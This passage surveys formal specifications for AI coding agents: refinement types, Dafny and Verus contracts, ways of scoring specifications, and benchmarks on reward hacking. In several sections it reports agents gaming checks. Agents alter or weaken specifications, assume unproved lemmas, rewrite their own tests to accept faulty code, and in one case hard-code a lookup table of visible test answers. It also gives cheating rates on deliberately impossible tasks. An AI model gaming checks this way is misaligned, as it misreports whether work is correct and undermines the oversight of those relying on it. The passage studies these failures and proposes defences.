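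But an agent could delete or weaken the type, which in Liquid Haskell sits in a special comment. It could also put `assume` in front of the type, which makes the checker accept it without proof. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Spiwack describes building a small logic solver in Rocq with a coding agent, which altered specifications and assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. Rocq is a different kind of tool, but agents could do the same with refinement types. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that any change to them is easy to see.

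### Enforcing ordinary types while a model writes

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces types while a language model writes code, whereas a checker normally examines the code afterward. The model produces code in small pieces called tokens. Before accepting a token, the system checks whether the unfinished program could still be completed without a type error. If not, it rules out that token and the model chooses another. In one example, the program passes the number `num` to a function that needs text. CodeLlama 34B originally left the error in, but with the constraint it added `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

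The researchers tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, compilation errors fell by more than half. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5–5.5% in relative terms, which would raise a 50% share to about 52 or 53%.

The TypeScript types in the experiment contain no logical conditions, so the result is not evidence about refinement types. Both readings of "remove duplicates" turn a list of numbers into a list of numbers, so the system would accept either. To support refinement types, it would have to determine whether any continuation of a partly written program could satisfy a logical condition, which is much harder. Today's agents can also run the compiler and fix type errors afterwards, so they would probably gain less from the method.

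### What programmers found when they used refinement types

Domínguez and Spiwack tried Liquid Haskell on a common problem in compilers. The Python function `lambda x: y` ignores its argument and returns y. If a compiler replaces y with an outside variable also called x, it gets `lambda x: x`, which wrongly returns the argument. The compiler should rename the argument first, giving something like `lambda z: x`.

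They wrote a type requiring any outside variable the result uses to belong to a given set. Their existing code satisfied it without changes. They then removed the renaming step, which introduced the bug that had motivated the type, and Liquid Haskell still reported no errors. The wrong result, `lambda x: x`, uses no outside variables, so it meets the condition. They fixed this with an abstract type, an ordinary feature of the language, which hides the set and lets other code add a variable only through a function that renames it when necessary.

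They also tried a larger program, which solves logical equations. Liquid Haskell took three minutes to check it, although only 11 seconds of that was spent in the solver. During the study, they found 18 bugs in the tooling, one of which forced them to assume the type of an important function instead of checking it. They are optimistic about refinement types in everyday programming but conclude that the tools are not ready for widespread use.

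Gamboa and colleagues observed or interviewed 19 developers, 12 of them new to Liquid Haskell, and identified nine barriers to using it. Some concern the tool, such as difficult installation and confusing error messages. One experienced user recalled a proof that took about five hours to run. An agent could take over some of this work, since it can keep trying corrections after repeated errors.

Other barriers would matter even if an agent wrote every line. Three of the new users consistently wrote postconditions that were too weak. One of them, writing the type of a function that removes one item from a queue, required the new queue to be shorter than the old one, when it should be shorter by exactly one. A function that threw away the whole queue would pass. An experienced user once added a definition that made every property in the program pass, then discovered that it contradicted another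 definition. A contradiction implies anything, so the solver could "prove" any property. The study was small and was not designed to measure how common these mistakes are, but the check succeeds in both cases, so the user has no reason to look further.

### How well models write refinement types

There is much less evidence on refinement types than on contracts. *Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference* reports the most direct measurement for Liquid Haskell. Its agent, LHC, adds refinement types to existing code and uses the checker to test them. On three Haskell packages that had previously taken experts days or weeks to annotate, it produced types for up to 94% of the functions, even with a fairly small model. But these types, like properties taken from code, can repeat a misreading of the request.

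Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, tested the opposite direction in F*. They gave models the type of a definition from a real project and asked for a program or proof that fits it. With ten attempts and no error messages, GPT-4 succeeded on 36% of definitions from projects that also supplied worked examples and 28% of those from other projects. StarCoder, a smaller model that they trained on F* code, reached 44% and 33%. Success fell as the types became more precise. The easiest types demanded little. The researchers note, for example, that a function that always returns 42 satisfies a type that only requires it to take a non-negative integer and return a non-negative integer.

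Those models are now far out of date. In *What's in a Proof?* (2025), an agent that planned its proof before writing F* code solved two tasks after seven and eight runs of the verifier, while o4-mini without the planning step solved neither within 30 runs. Two tasks are too few to establish a success rate.

Larger demonstrations followed. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for about 50 textbook algorithms in roughly a month. Swamy wrote none of it by hand. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes agents building a verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections. Their version exchanged data with the widely used OpenSSL library. These projects show that models can write F* at scale, but they rely heavily on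 Pulse, a language within F* whose functions have `requires` and `ensures` clauses. They are therefore evidence about contracts at least as much as about refinement types. They also don't report how often agents fail. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) call their own account of this kind of work anecdotal.

Neither Liquid Haskell nor Flux appears to have a large public benchmark comparable to the vericoding one. Current agents would probably do well on simple refinement types, because the logical questions resemble those in Dafny and the solver does much of the proving. That could also make refinement types cheaper than full proofs, which in Spiwack's Rocq project cost roughly 100 times as much to generate as the program.

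## Checking whether a specification says what was meant

A verifier cannot detect that a contract describes the wrong function. But someone who knows that the input [1,2,3,2,4] should produce [1,3,4] can test the contract by checking that it accepts this output and rejects wrong ones.

### Scoring a specification on right and wrong outputs

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns this idea into two measures. Let T be a set of tests, each pairing an input i with its correct output o, and let φ(i, o) be true when the specification accepts the pair. The specification is sound on T if φ(i, o) is true for every test. To measure completeness, a tool alters the outputs to produce wrong pairs, or mutants, and counts how many the specification rejects:

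completeness = mutants that φ rejects / all mutants

Both measures are narrower than full soundness and completeness, which concern every possible implementation. The table applies the two measures to the running example, using one test and six mutants of [1,3,4]. Each column adds a rule to the previous one.

| Mutant | Every number in the result occurs once in the input | Plus: every such number is in the result | Plus: the result keeps the input's order, without repeats |
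|---|---|---|---|
| [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,3] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,3,4] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1,3,4,5] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [3,1,4] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 2/6 (33%) | 4/6 (67%) | 6/6 (100%) |

All three versions accept [1,3,4], so they are sound on this test. The last rule takes two lines of Python:

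```python
positions = [numbers.index(item) for item in result]
assert all(p < q for p, q in zip(positions, positions[1:]))
```

The code looks up the position in the input of each number in the result and requires these positions to increase. The positions are 2, 0 and 4 for [3,1,4], and 0, 0, 2 and 4 for [1,1,3,4], so both results fail.

These scores are only as reliable as the tests and mutants used to compute them. The rule `len(result) == 3` accepts [1,3,4] and rejects five of the six mutants. That is a better score than the middle column's, but the rule is useless as a description of the function. A second test, in which [5,5] gives [], would show that the rule is unsound. Lahiri's tool mutated lists only by dropping an element or inserting a random number. It could never have produced [3,1,4], so a contract that ignored order would not have scored lower for doing so.

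### When a complete specification restates the program

Together, the three rules allow exactly one output for each input, so they determine the same function as the program. They take four lines of Python compared with the program's one, but they don't describe how to build the list, and a reader can judge each rule separately.

The rule about order is right only if the user cares about order, and an automatic tool that counts every output other than the expected one as wrong cannot determine whether the user does. A score below 100% is therefore not always a fault, and a writer who aims for 100% may copy the reference program. Endres and colleagues saw signs of this in model-written postconditions. Completeness was slightly higher when they included a reference solution in the prompt, apparently because more of the postconditions reimplemented that solution.

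*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) requires the contract and code to match exactly. Dafny tries to prove that any output satisfying the postcondition equals what the program returns. The Dafny contract for the running example would fail, because it also permits [3,1,4] and [1,1,3,4]. But a program that keeps one copy of each number would pass with a contract describing exactly that, even if the user wanted [1,3,4]. The method therefore also translates the contract into English for the user to confirm.

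Zeng and colleagues had the model write specifications without recursive definitions so that they would not give away the implementation. But when Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote Rocq specifications by hand for all 164 HumanEval problems in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, they used recursive functions in about 40% of them. Versions without recursive functions were longer, less readable and harder to use in proofs. A readable specification therefore seems to need some overlap with the program, at least for small functions.

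### Early measurements

Endres and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of model-written specifications, using models that are now long out of date. They measured completeness with wrong programs instead of altered outputs, and counted a program as rejected if the postcondition rejected at least one of the program's outputs on the test inputs. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong programs. Some were attempts at a correct solution that failed the tests, and others came from a prompt that asked for an error. The table gives GPT-4's results on the HumanEval problems when it saw only the description.

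| The prompt asked for | Postconditions sound on the tests | Problems with a sound postcondition among ten attempts | Wrong programs that a sound postcondition rejected, on average | The same, for honest mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole behaviour | 63% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| One aspect of the behaviour | 77% | 96% | 52% | 40% |

Prompts that asked for less produced postconditions that were correct more often but much weaker. The paper's summary reports 96% and 81% together, although they come from different prompts. Unintentional mistakes were also harder to catch than planted ones, so a benchmark that relies on planted errors probably overstates how well the specifications catch errors.

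Some kinds of postcondition rejected far more of the honest mistakes than others. Nearly half of the 900 postconditions that the researchers classified by hand included a check on the type of the result, such as that it is an integer. These rejected only 14% of the honest mistakes on average. In the running example, "the result is a list" would accept all six mutants. Postconditions that required part of the result to equal another expression rejected 82%.

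The postconditions also caught 64 historical bugs in real Java projects. One was in a function that reversed the direction of a line but lost precision. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one, and the faulty code failed it.

Contracts in Dafny often contain a `forall` that a computer cannot run directly, so Lahiri uses the verifier to test them. His tool replaces the body of a method with a line that returns the test's expected output, and Dafny tries to prove that the contract holds. The tool then repeats this with altered outputs, for which the proof should fail. A proof can also fail because Dafny cannot find it, even though the contract holds. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely here, since Dafny has already proved the contract for the correct output.

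He applied the tool to Dafny contracts that other researchers had labelled by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The scores mostly agreed with the labels, but there were exceptions. GPT-4 had written one contract, labelled strong, for a method that finds the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and allowed no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it therefore accepted [4] as well as the correct answer, [4,5]. The contract scored 0.6, and changing `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("exactly when") in the first condition would fix it. Another "strong" contract, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a method could satisfy it by always returning an enormous number. In three other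 cases, the contract failed on tests that people had copied wrongly, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

The collection also had a version of "remove duplicates". GPT-4's contract kept one copy of each repeated number, but the task was to remove every copy. Both the human label and Lahiri's tool marked the contract as wrong. The tool could catch the error only because someone had already written the expected outputs.

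Lahiri had checked only 64 of the 153 contracts when he published. The verifier could not check some of the rest even on a single example. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, it has to consider every smaller number that might divide it. Later reviews of the same collection were more critical of the human-written specifications. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

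### How well newer models write specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write preconditions and postconditions in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. After a program passes the site's official tests, a rival can "hack" it by submitting an input designed to break it. A successful hack produces an unusually realistic wrong output, since it comes from code that a real programmer wrote. Hacks that the site refuses as invalid are also useful, because a good precondition should reject them.

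Agents saw three correct examples per problem and no wrong ones. A specification counted as a success only if it handled every hidden case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes each. The open-weight models reached at most 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better, but the pattern of errors is informative. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and correct output for 76.6% of the problems, and about a quarter of those also accepted something they should have rejected. (Agarwal and colleagues swap Lahiri's terms, so they call a specification "unsound" when it accepts something wrong.)

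GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain most of the failures. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) reports a similar gap between solving problems and specifying them across 15 models that wrote conditions in Python. It also reports much worse results for whole repositories than for single functions.

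Other low scores are harder to interpret. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a specification needed a Rocq proof for each test. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed all the stages for 28% of the HumanEval problems. But when the researchers substituted their own carefully reviewed specifications, the same model could complete the proofs for only 30%. The model's skill at proving limited its score, so the 28% is weak evidence of how good its specifications were. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by compiling a specification into ordinary Rust code, which they ran whenever the verifier could not decide a case.

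They also tried the cheaper option of asking a model whether a specification matched the problem. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### Proofs of contracts that require very little

A high verification rate can hide contracts that say almost nothing about the result. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, therefore split "verified" into three levels. They reproduced a published pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then converts to Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. HumanEval's problems, with ten attempts each, gave these results:

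| Level | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the code | 99.1% of all attempts |
| The code has at least one postcondition | 5.3% of accepted samples |
| A postcondition refers to a predicate or function defined in the separate specification | 1.9% of accepted samples |

Dafny therefore had no postcondition to prove for nearly 95% of the accepted samples, though it had still shown that the code terminates and does not read outside its arrays. The gap was about as wide on two collections of harder problems.

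The contrast between 99.1% and 1.9% is less serious than it looks. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the original pipeline never asked for postconditions. Its example prompt contains a method without one, followed by test statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs, and the model copied that form. The code was mostly good, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests. The mistake is treating the verification rate as evidence that the results are correct.

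The 1.9% also depends on where the model writes the specification. The check looks for a name from the separate specification file, so it rejects a meaningful postcondition written directly in the contract, such as the one-line Dafny postcondition for "remove duplicates". It would also accept a contract that referred to a predicate called `Correct`, even if the specification defined `Correct` as `true`. So the 5.3% is a better guide to how many proofs concerned the result at all, although some of those postconditions may be trivial too.

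In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own pipeline, which rejects any component that fails the naming check. Among the Rust programs in which Dafny had verified every component, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on another (229 of 1,545). A weak or mistaken specification is the obvious explanation for such failures, but the researchers caution that they could also come from errors in translating Dafny to Rust, in the test setup or in the benchmark's answers.

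Looking only at failed programs may understate the problem, because a correct program can have a poor contract. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were both verified and passed the hidden tests. The researchers then checked the contracts, in part by running each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 programs, or 41%, had contracts that passed. In the rest, the code was apparently right but the proof did not cover the full requirement. That may do no harm until an agent changes the program and relies on the old contract to catch mistakes.

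### Translating the contract back into English

Tests can check a contract only where someone knows the right outputs. A model could compare the contract with the request directly, but seeing "sort a list" first can bias it toward reading the contract as a description of sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to avoid this. One translates the contract into English without seeing the request. The other, the judge, sees only that translation and the request, and compares them.

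One of their examples is a method that "removes the front element" of an array. Its contract contains

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

where `a` is the original array and `c` the result. The slice stops one short of the end, so it drops the last element. The translating model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge noticed that the request was about the first. The method might also have caught the reversed condition on admin tokens described earlier, because a blind translation would have read "every admin account gets an admin token".

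To measure the benefit, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal statement. Only 362 are Dafny contracts. The rest are competition mathematics problems in Lean, Rocq and a similar proof system, Isabelle. Most of the mismatched pairs were made by deliberately introducing an error into the requirement or the formal statement, so a judge might score well just by spotting signs of editing. To guard against this, the researchers made about a third of the pairs rewrites that keep the original meaning. The score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs that the judge approved and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it flagged.

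| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the formal statement | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

About half of the improvement comes from the list, which claimcheck's judge also had. A fair estimate is therefore that the two steps add 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the mismatched contracts and wrongly disputed about 8% of the matching ones. On Lean, it became more lenient with both kinds of contract, and the share of mismatches it caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. For a user mainly worried about missing a wrong contract, fewer false alarms would not make up for that drop.

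Hiding the request from the translator seems to matter. When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request, the share of mismatches the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

The benefit is smaller when the judge is a stronger model. Weaker models gained as much as 27 points over a single reading. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91 to 95 in a single reading, and it did about as well with the list as with claimcheck. This comparison used a version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the contract. That version scored lower than the blind one in the main experiment, so the blind version might keep a small advantage. The planted errors may also have been too easy to reveal differences between strong systems. Amster and colleagues cite one earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models and labelled by people, in which translating back did worse than direct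 judgement. It is unclear whether the gains Amster and colleagues found carry over to mistakes that models make on their own.

Even a perfect comparison would not resolve the ambiguity of "remove duplicates". One contract translates as "the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input", and the other as "the result contains every number in the input". A judge could reasonably approve either. The translation might still help if the user reads it, since it states the agent's interpretation in different words from the request.

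### Contracts that follow faulty code

Agents often write a contract for code that already exists, and the code may be wrong. The faulty `remove_duplicates` from the section on property-based tests, for example, keeps every number that occurs an odd number of times. A model that studies this code could write

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] % 2 == 1
```

where `% 2 == 1` means "is odd". The contract describes the code well, and with suitable invariants Dafny could prove it. It even accepts [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] and rejects four of the six mutants, the same score as the correct two-rule version. Only a test such as [0,0,0] would expose it. This is the same danger as with properties copied from code, except that the result now carries a proof.

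In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in C. They took 903 programming contest submissions that gave wrong answers. Three models received each program with its problem statement, but were not told that the code was faulty, and wrote a contract for the Frama-C verifier. Verification should fail if the contract is faithful to the problem statement.

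| Model | Contracts that passed by following the faulty code | Contracts that passed because they were too weak | Faulty programs that got a faithful contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 | 35 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 6 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | 33 | 24.3% |

Misled contracts outnumbered weak ones for every model, though only narrowly for DeepSeek. The contracts were sorted automatically by how they behaved on up to 40 tests, and this sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement. But people also found more misled contracts than weak ones, 48 to 27, among the 150 they classified by hand.

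Overall, only 4% to 9% of the faulty programs passed, depending on the model. More often, the contract failed to verify for some other reason, such as being malformed, wrong in a different way, or too complex to classify. Even when the models had both the problem statement and a correct program, they wrote a contract that verified in only 18% of cases. With so many failures on correct programs, a user could infer little from a failure on a faulty one. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered these figures.

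Verifier feedback did not reliably help with faulty programs. Across the three models, the share of faithful contracts was 24.9% with a basic prompt and 29.5% with repeated repair. For GPT-5.5, though, the share peaked after one round of repair and then fell. An agent trying to make verification succeed can correct the contract or change it to match the code, and it cannot tell from the error message which is appropriate.

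More capable agents show the same tendency in real software. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 291 tasks built from 13 Python repositories. In each task, an agent received one requirement, the repository and an implementation, then wrote checks and test scenarios to run them on. The checks had to reject a version that broke the requirement and accept versions that met it, including some that differed from the implementation the agent had seen. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks. On 15–27% of tasks, the checks rejected a version that met the requirement, typically because they tested for details of the code that the requirement did not mention.

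The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the faulty version. In both cases, they instructed the agents to treat the requirement as the standard.

| Agent | Faithful checks, shown correct code | Faithful checks, shown faulty code | Checks that rejected the correct code, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 65% | 46% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 4% → 31% |
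| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 28% | 15% → 41% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 0% → 12% |

When their own checks failed on the faulty code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually assumed the checks were wrong and changed them, so they accepted the bug much more often. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually assumed the code was wrong. They caught the bug about as often as before, but many of their checks also included invented requirements that the correct version did not meet.

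One obvious remedy is to write the contract before looking at the code, but a proof also needs loop invariants, which depend on the code. When Wang and colleagues gave models only the problem statement and the function's signature, just 9% of the contracts for correct programs verified. They also tried having the model work out the precondition and postcondition from the problem statement before it saw the program and wrote the full contract. This alone made almost no difference, producing 680 faithful contracts for faulty programs compared with 676 without it. But the model could still revise its conditions after seeing the program. A stricter arrangement would lock the postcondition once someone has approved it and let the agent add only invariants, much as Lean's kernel accepted proofs about Signal only if they matched the approved specification.

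## Whether specifications reduce reward hacking

Locking an approved postcondition removes one opportunity for reward hacking. How many remain depends mostly on how much of the program's behaviour the postcondition covers.

### Why a lookup table cannot pass a proof

Suppose a user wants [1,3,4] and gives the agent three example tests. This function passes all of them:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
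    answers = {(1, 2, 3, 2, 4): [1, 3, 4], (5, 5): [], (1, 2, 3): [1, 2, 3]}
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), [])
```

A program can pass its tests without solving the task by looking up each input in a table of expected answers and returning an empty list for anything else. Adding more tests doesn't prevent this if the agent can see them, because it can add their answers to the table.

A property-based test is much harder to pass this way because the agent does not know which inputs the generator will produce. The `short_lists` generator from the earlier example can produce about 11 billion different lists. A program that is right on half of them has less than one chance in 10^30 of passing 100 random inputs. However, a program that is wrong on 1 in 100 still passes 37% of the time, as shown in the earlier table. To game the test, an agent would need a program that is right on nearly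 every input, and writing the real function is usually easier. This protection disappears if the test uses a fixed random seed, because the generator then produces the same inputs on every run, and an agent that can see them can put them in a table too.

A proof has to cover every permitted input. The lookup table violates the postcondition on the list [7], because the function returns an empty list although 7 occurs once in the input. A correct verifier never accepts a proof of a false statement, however long the agent tries.

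| Program | Three example tests | Three property tests with 100 lists each | Proof of the Dafny postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for the example tests | passes | almost certainly fails | impossible |
| Right except on one particular list of ten digits | passes | almost certainly passes | impossible |
| Right numbers in reverse order | fails | passes | possible |

Because the Dafny postcondition leaves out order, it is worth keeping a few example tests even when there is a contract.

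### Ways around a proof and how to block them

An agent that cannot prove its code correct can change the specification instead of fixing the code. It can make the specification describe what the code already does, or weaken it until it requires almost nothing. It can also leave the specification unchanged and base the proof on an unproved assumption. The coding agent Spiwack used in Rocq altered specifications and assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove.

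The Signal project checks the finished proof against a locked copy of the approved specification. This defends against changes to the specification after approval, but it does not help if the specification was already too weak when someone approved it.

Assumptions need a separate rule because an agent can introduce one without changing the contract. In Verus, an `assume` statement adds an unproved fact to a proof, and an axiomatic lemma has a contract but no body to justify it. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a case study in verifying a linked list, aims to minimise both. The first version in the study, written by hand by people learning Verus, contained nine `assume` statements about which parts of the list remain reachable after a change. Programmers also use assumptions as placeholders, so an assumption is not in itself a sign of cheating. But with these nine in place, the proof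 shows only that the contract holds if all the assumed facts are true.

A tool can reject any proof that contains an assumption. A complete ban is impractical for a program that calls an unverified library, because the proof has to assume what the library does. In that case a reviewer could approve a fixed list of assumptions, and the tool could reject any others.

Another defence is to have a second agent write the contract, since that agent gains nothing from making it weaker. The second agent may still misread the request in the same way as the first, especially if both use the same model.

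### Training a model to write contracts

The temptation to write an empty contract is easiest to see in training, where the reward is a number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained small models to add contracts and loop invariants to existing Dafny programs. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score had four parts:

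| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a usable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies the program | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

The postcondition `ensures true` allows any result, but it compiles and verifies, so it would earn 0.50, while a useful contract that narrowly fails verification would earn 0.20. A model trained on these rewards alone could learn to write an empty contract whenever a proof looked difficult. Huang and colleagues therefore gave zero to vacuous contracts, including those with the precondition `requires false`, which no caller can meet. They also gave zero to any output that contained an `assume` statement or changed the program.

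They did not train a model without these penalties, so the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the problem but does not measure it. They did remove other parts of the reward for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs its contracts rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, the share rose to 29.4%, but the model learned to write strict contracts that Dafny could not prove, and Dafny verified fewer of the programs than before the training.

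In one of the paper's examples, the code being specified is a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract did not specify when the answer must be "yes". An alternative to SpecRL's reward gave full marks to any contract at least as strong as the reference, so the model gained nothing by writing a stronger one. The model trained on that reward wrote a contract that required a "yes" only for a match in the first position, and it rejected five of eight wrong outputs. The contract from SpecRL required a "yes" for a match in any position and rejected all eight.

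SpecRL creates wrong outputs by running a program and altering its results. This teaches the model to describe the program accurately, including any bugs.

### What the gap on SpecBench measures

Few agents have to prove anything about a large program, so the main check on their work is usually a test suite. SpecBench measures how misleading that can be. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that exercise one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

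gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger for bigger programs. The gap's 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's lines of code. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

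The clearest case of gaming came from the C compiler task. A Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A system that collects many attempts and keeps the one with the best score may therefore deliver a cheat even if the agent seldom cheats.

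Such deliberate exploits were rare, however, and weaker models had larger gaps. Willingness to cheat does not obviously explain this pattern. It is more likely that weaker models can make each feature work alone but cannot design the shared structure that lets the features work together. Zhao and colleagues say the most common failure, in which an agent builds features that do not share information, is not deliberate hacking. It still counts as reward hacking in the broad sense, because the score is high and the program is wrong.

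Two of their other experiments also suggest that inability explains much of the gap. In one, they added visible tests that combined features, some about as hard as the held-out tests. If agents had only been doing the minimum to pass the visible tests, the added tests should have narrowed the gap consistently. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks.

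The other experiment tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a test suite other than SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, although nobody had optimised it for either set. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite used to build the compiler contained only valid programs. A gap can therefore appear without gaming when the tests used in development don't cover a requirement.

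Better checks can redirect an agent that is able to do the work, but they cannot give an agent skill it lacks. They help the user in both cases, because a contract that covers features used together would expose a broken program that now looks finished.

Asking an agent to watch for its own gaming is less dependable. In an earlier study printed with SpecBench, agents optimised code for speed or for a score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers checked whether the gains carried over to realistic use. In some runs, the agent also reviewed its history for signs of gaming after each apparent improvement. With this review, the share of tasks where only the visible measure improved fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for GPU code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% for scheduling and packing problems.

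### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates gaming from inability by making it impossible to pass honestly. It altered tests from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in Python projects, so that they contradicted the written request. "One-off" tasks changed one expected value, so a test might require the input [1,2,3,2,4] to produce [1,3,5]. "Conflicting" tasks added a second expected answer for the same input, so the result might have to be both [1,3,4] and [1,2,3,4]. The instructions told agents to follow the request and to stop and report any faulty test. An agent could pass only by violating the request, for example by editing the tests or treating the tested input as a special case.

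*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) give rates for newer Claude models. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks altered in the same way.

| Model | Tasks | Share passed by cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
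| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench, altered tests | 81% | Biyani and Dvijotham |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 28–30% | Liang and colleagues |
| Fable 5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 18% | Liang and colleagues |
| Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% | Ghosh |
| Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% | Ghosh |
| Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% | Ghosh |

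The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different harnesses and limits. Averages also hide differences between task types. Sonnet 5.5, for example, passed 43% of the one-off tasks and none of the conflicting ones. Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the message limit as honest, which may lower their figures slightly. Some of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how training affects misbehaviour, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because altering the tests had broken the test files. If no agent could pass those 66, a rate of 29% on all the conflicting tasks would be about 36% on the working ones.

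GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be an unusually bad case. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Some newer models do much better. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for rule violations among passing solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that are not deliberately impossible. It found violations in 68% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing solutions and in none of GPT-6 Astra's 96. The share fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1.

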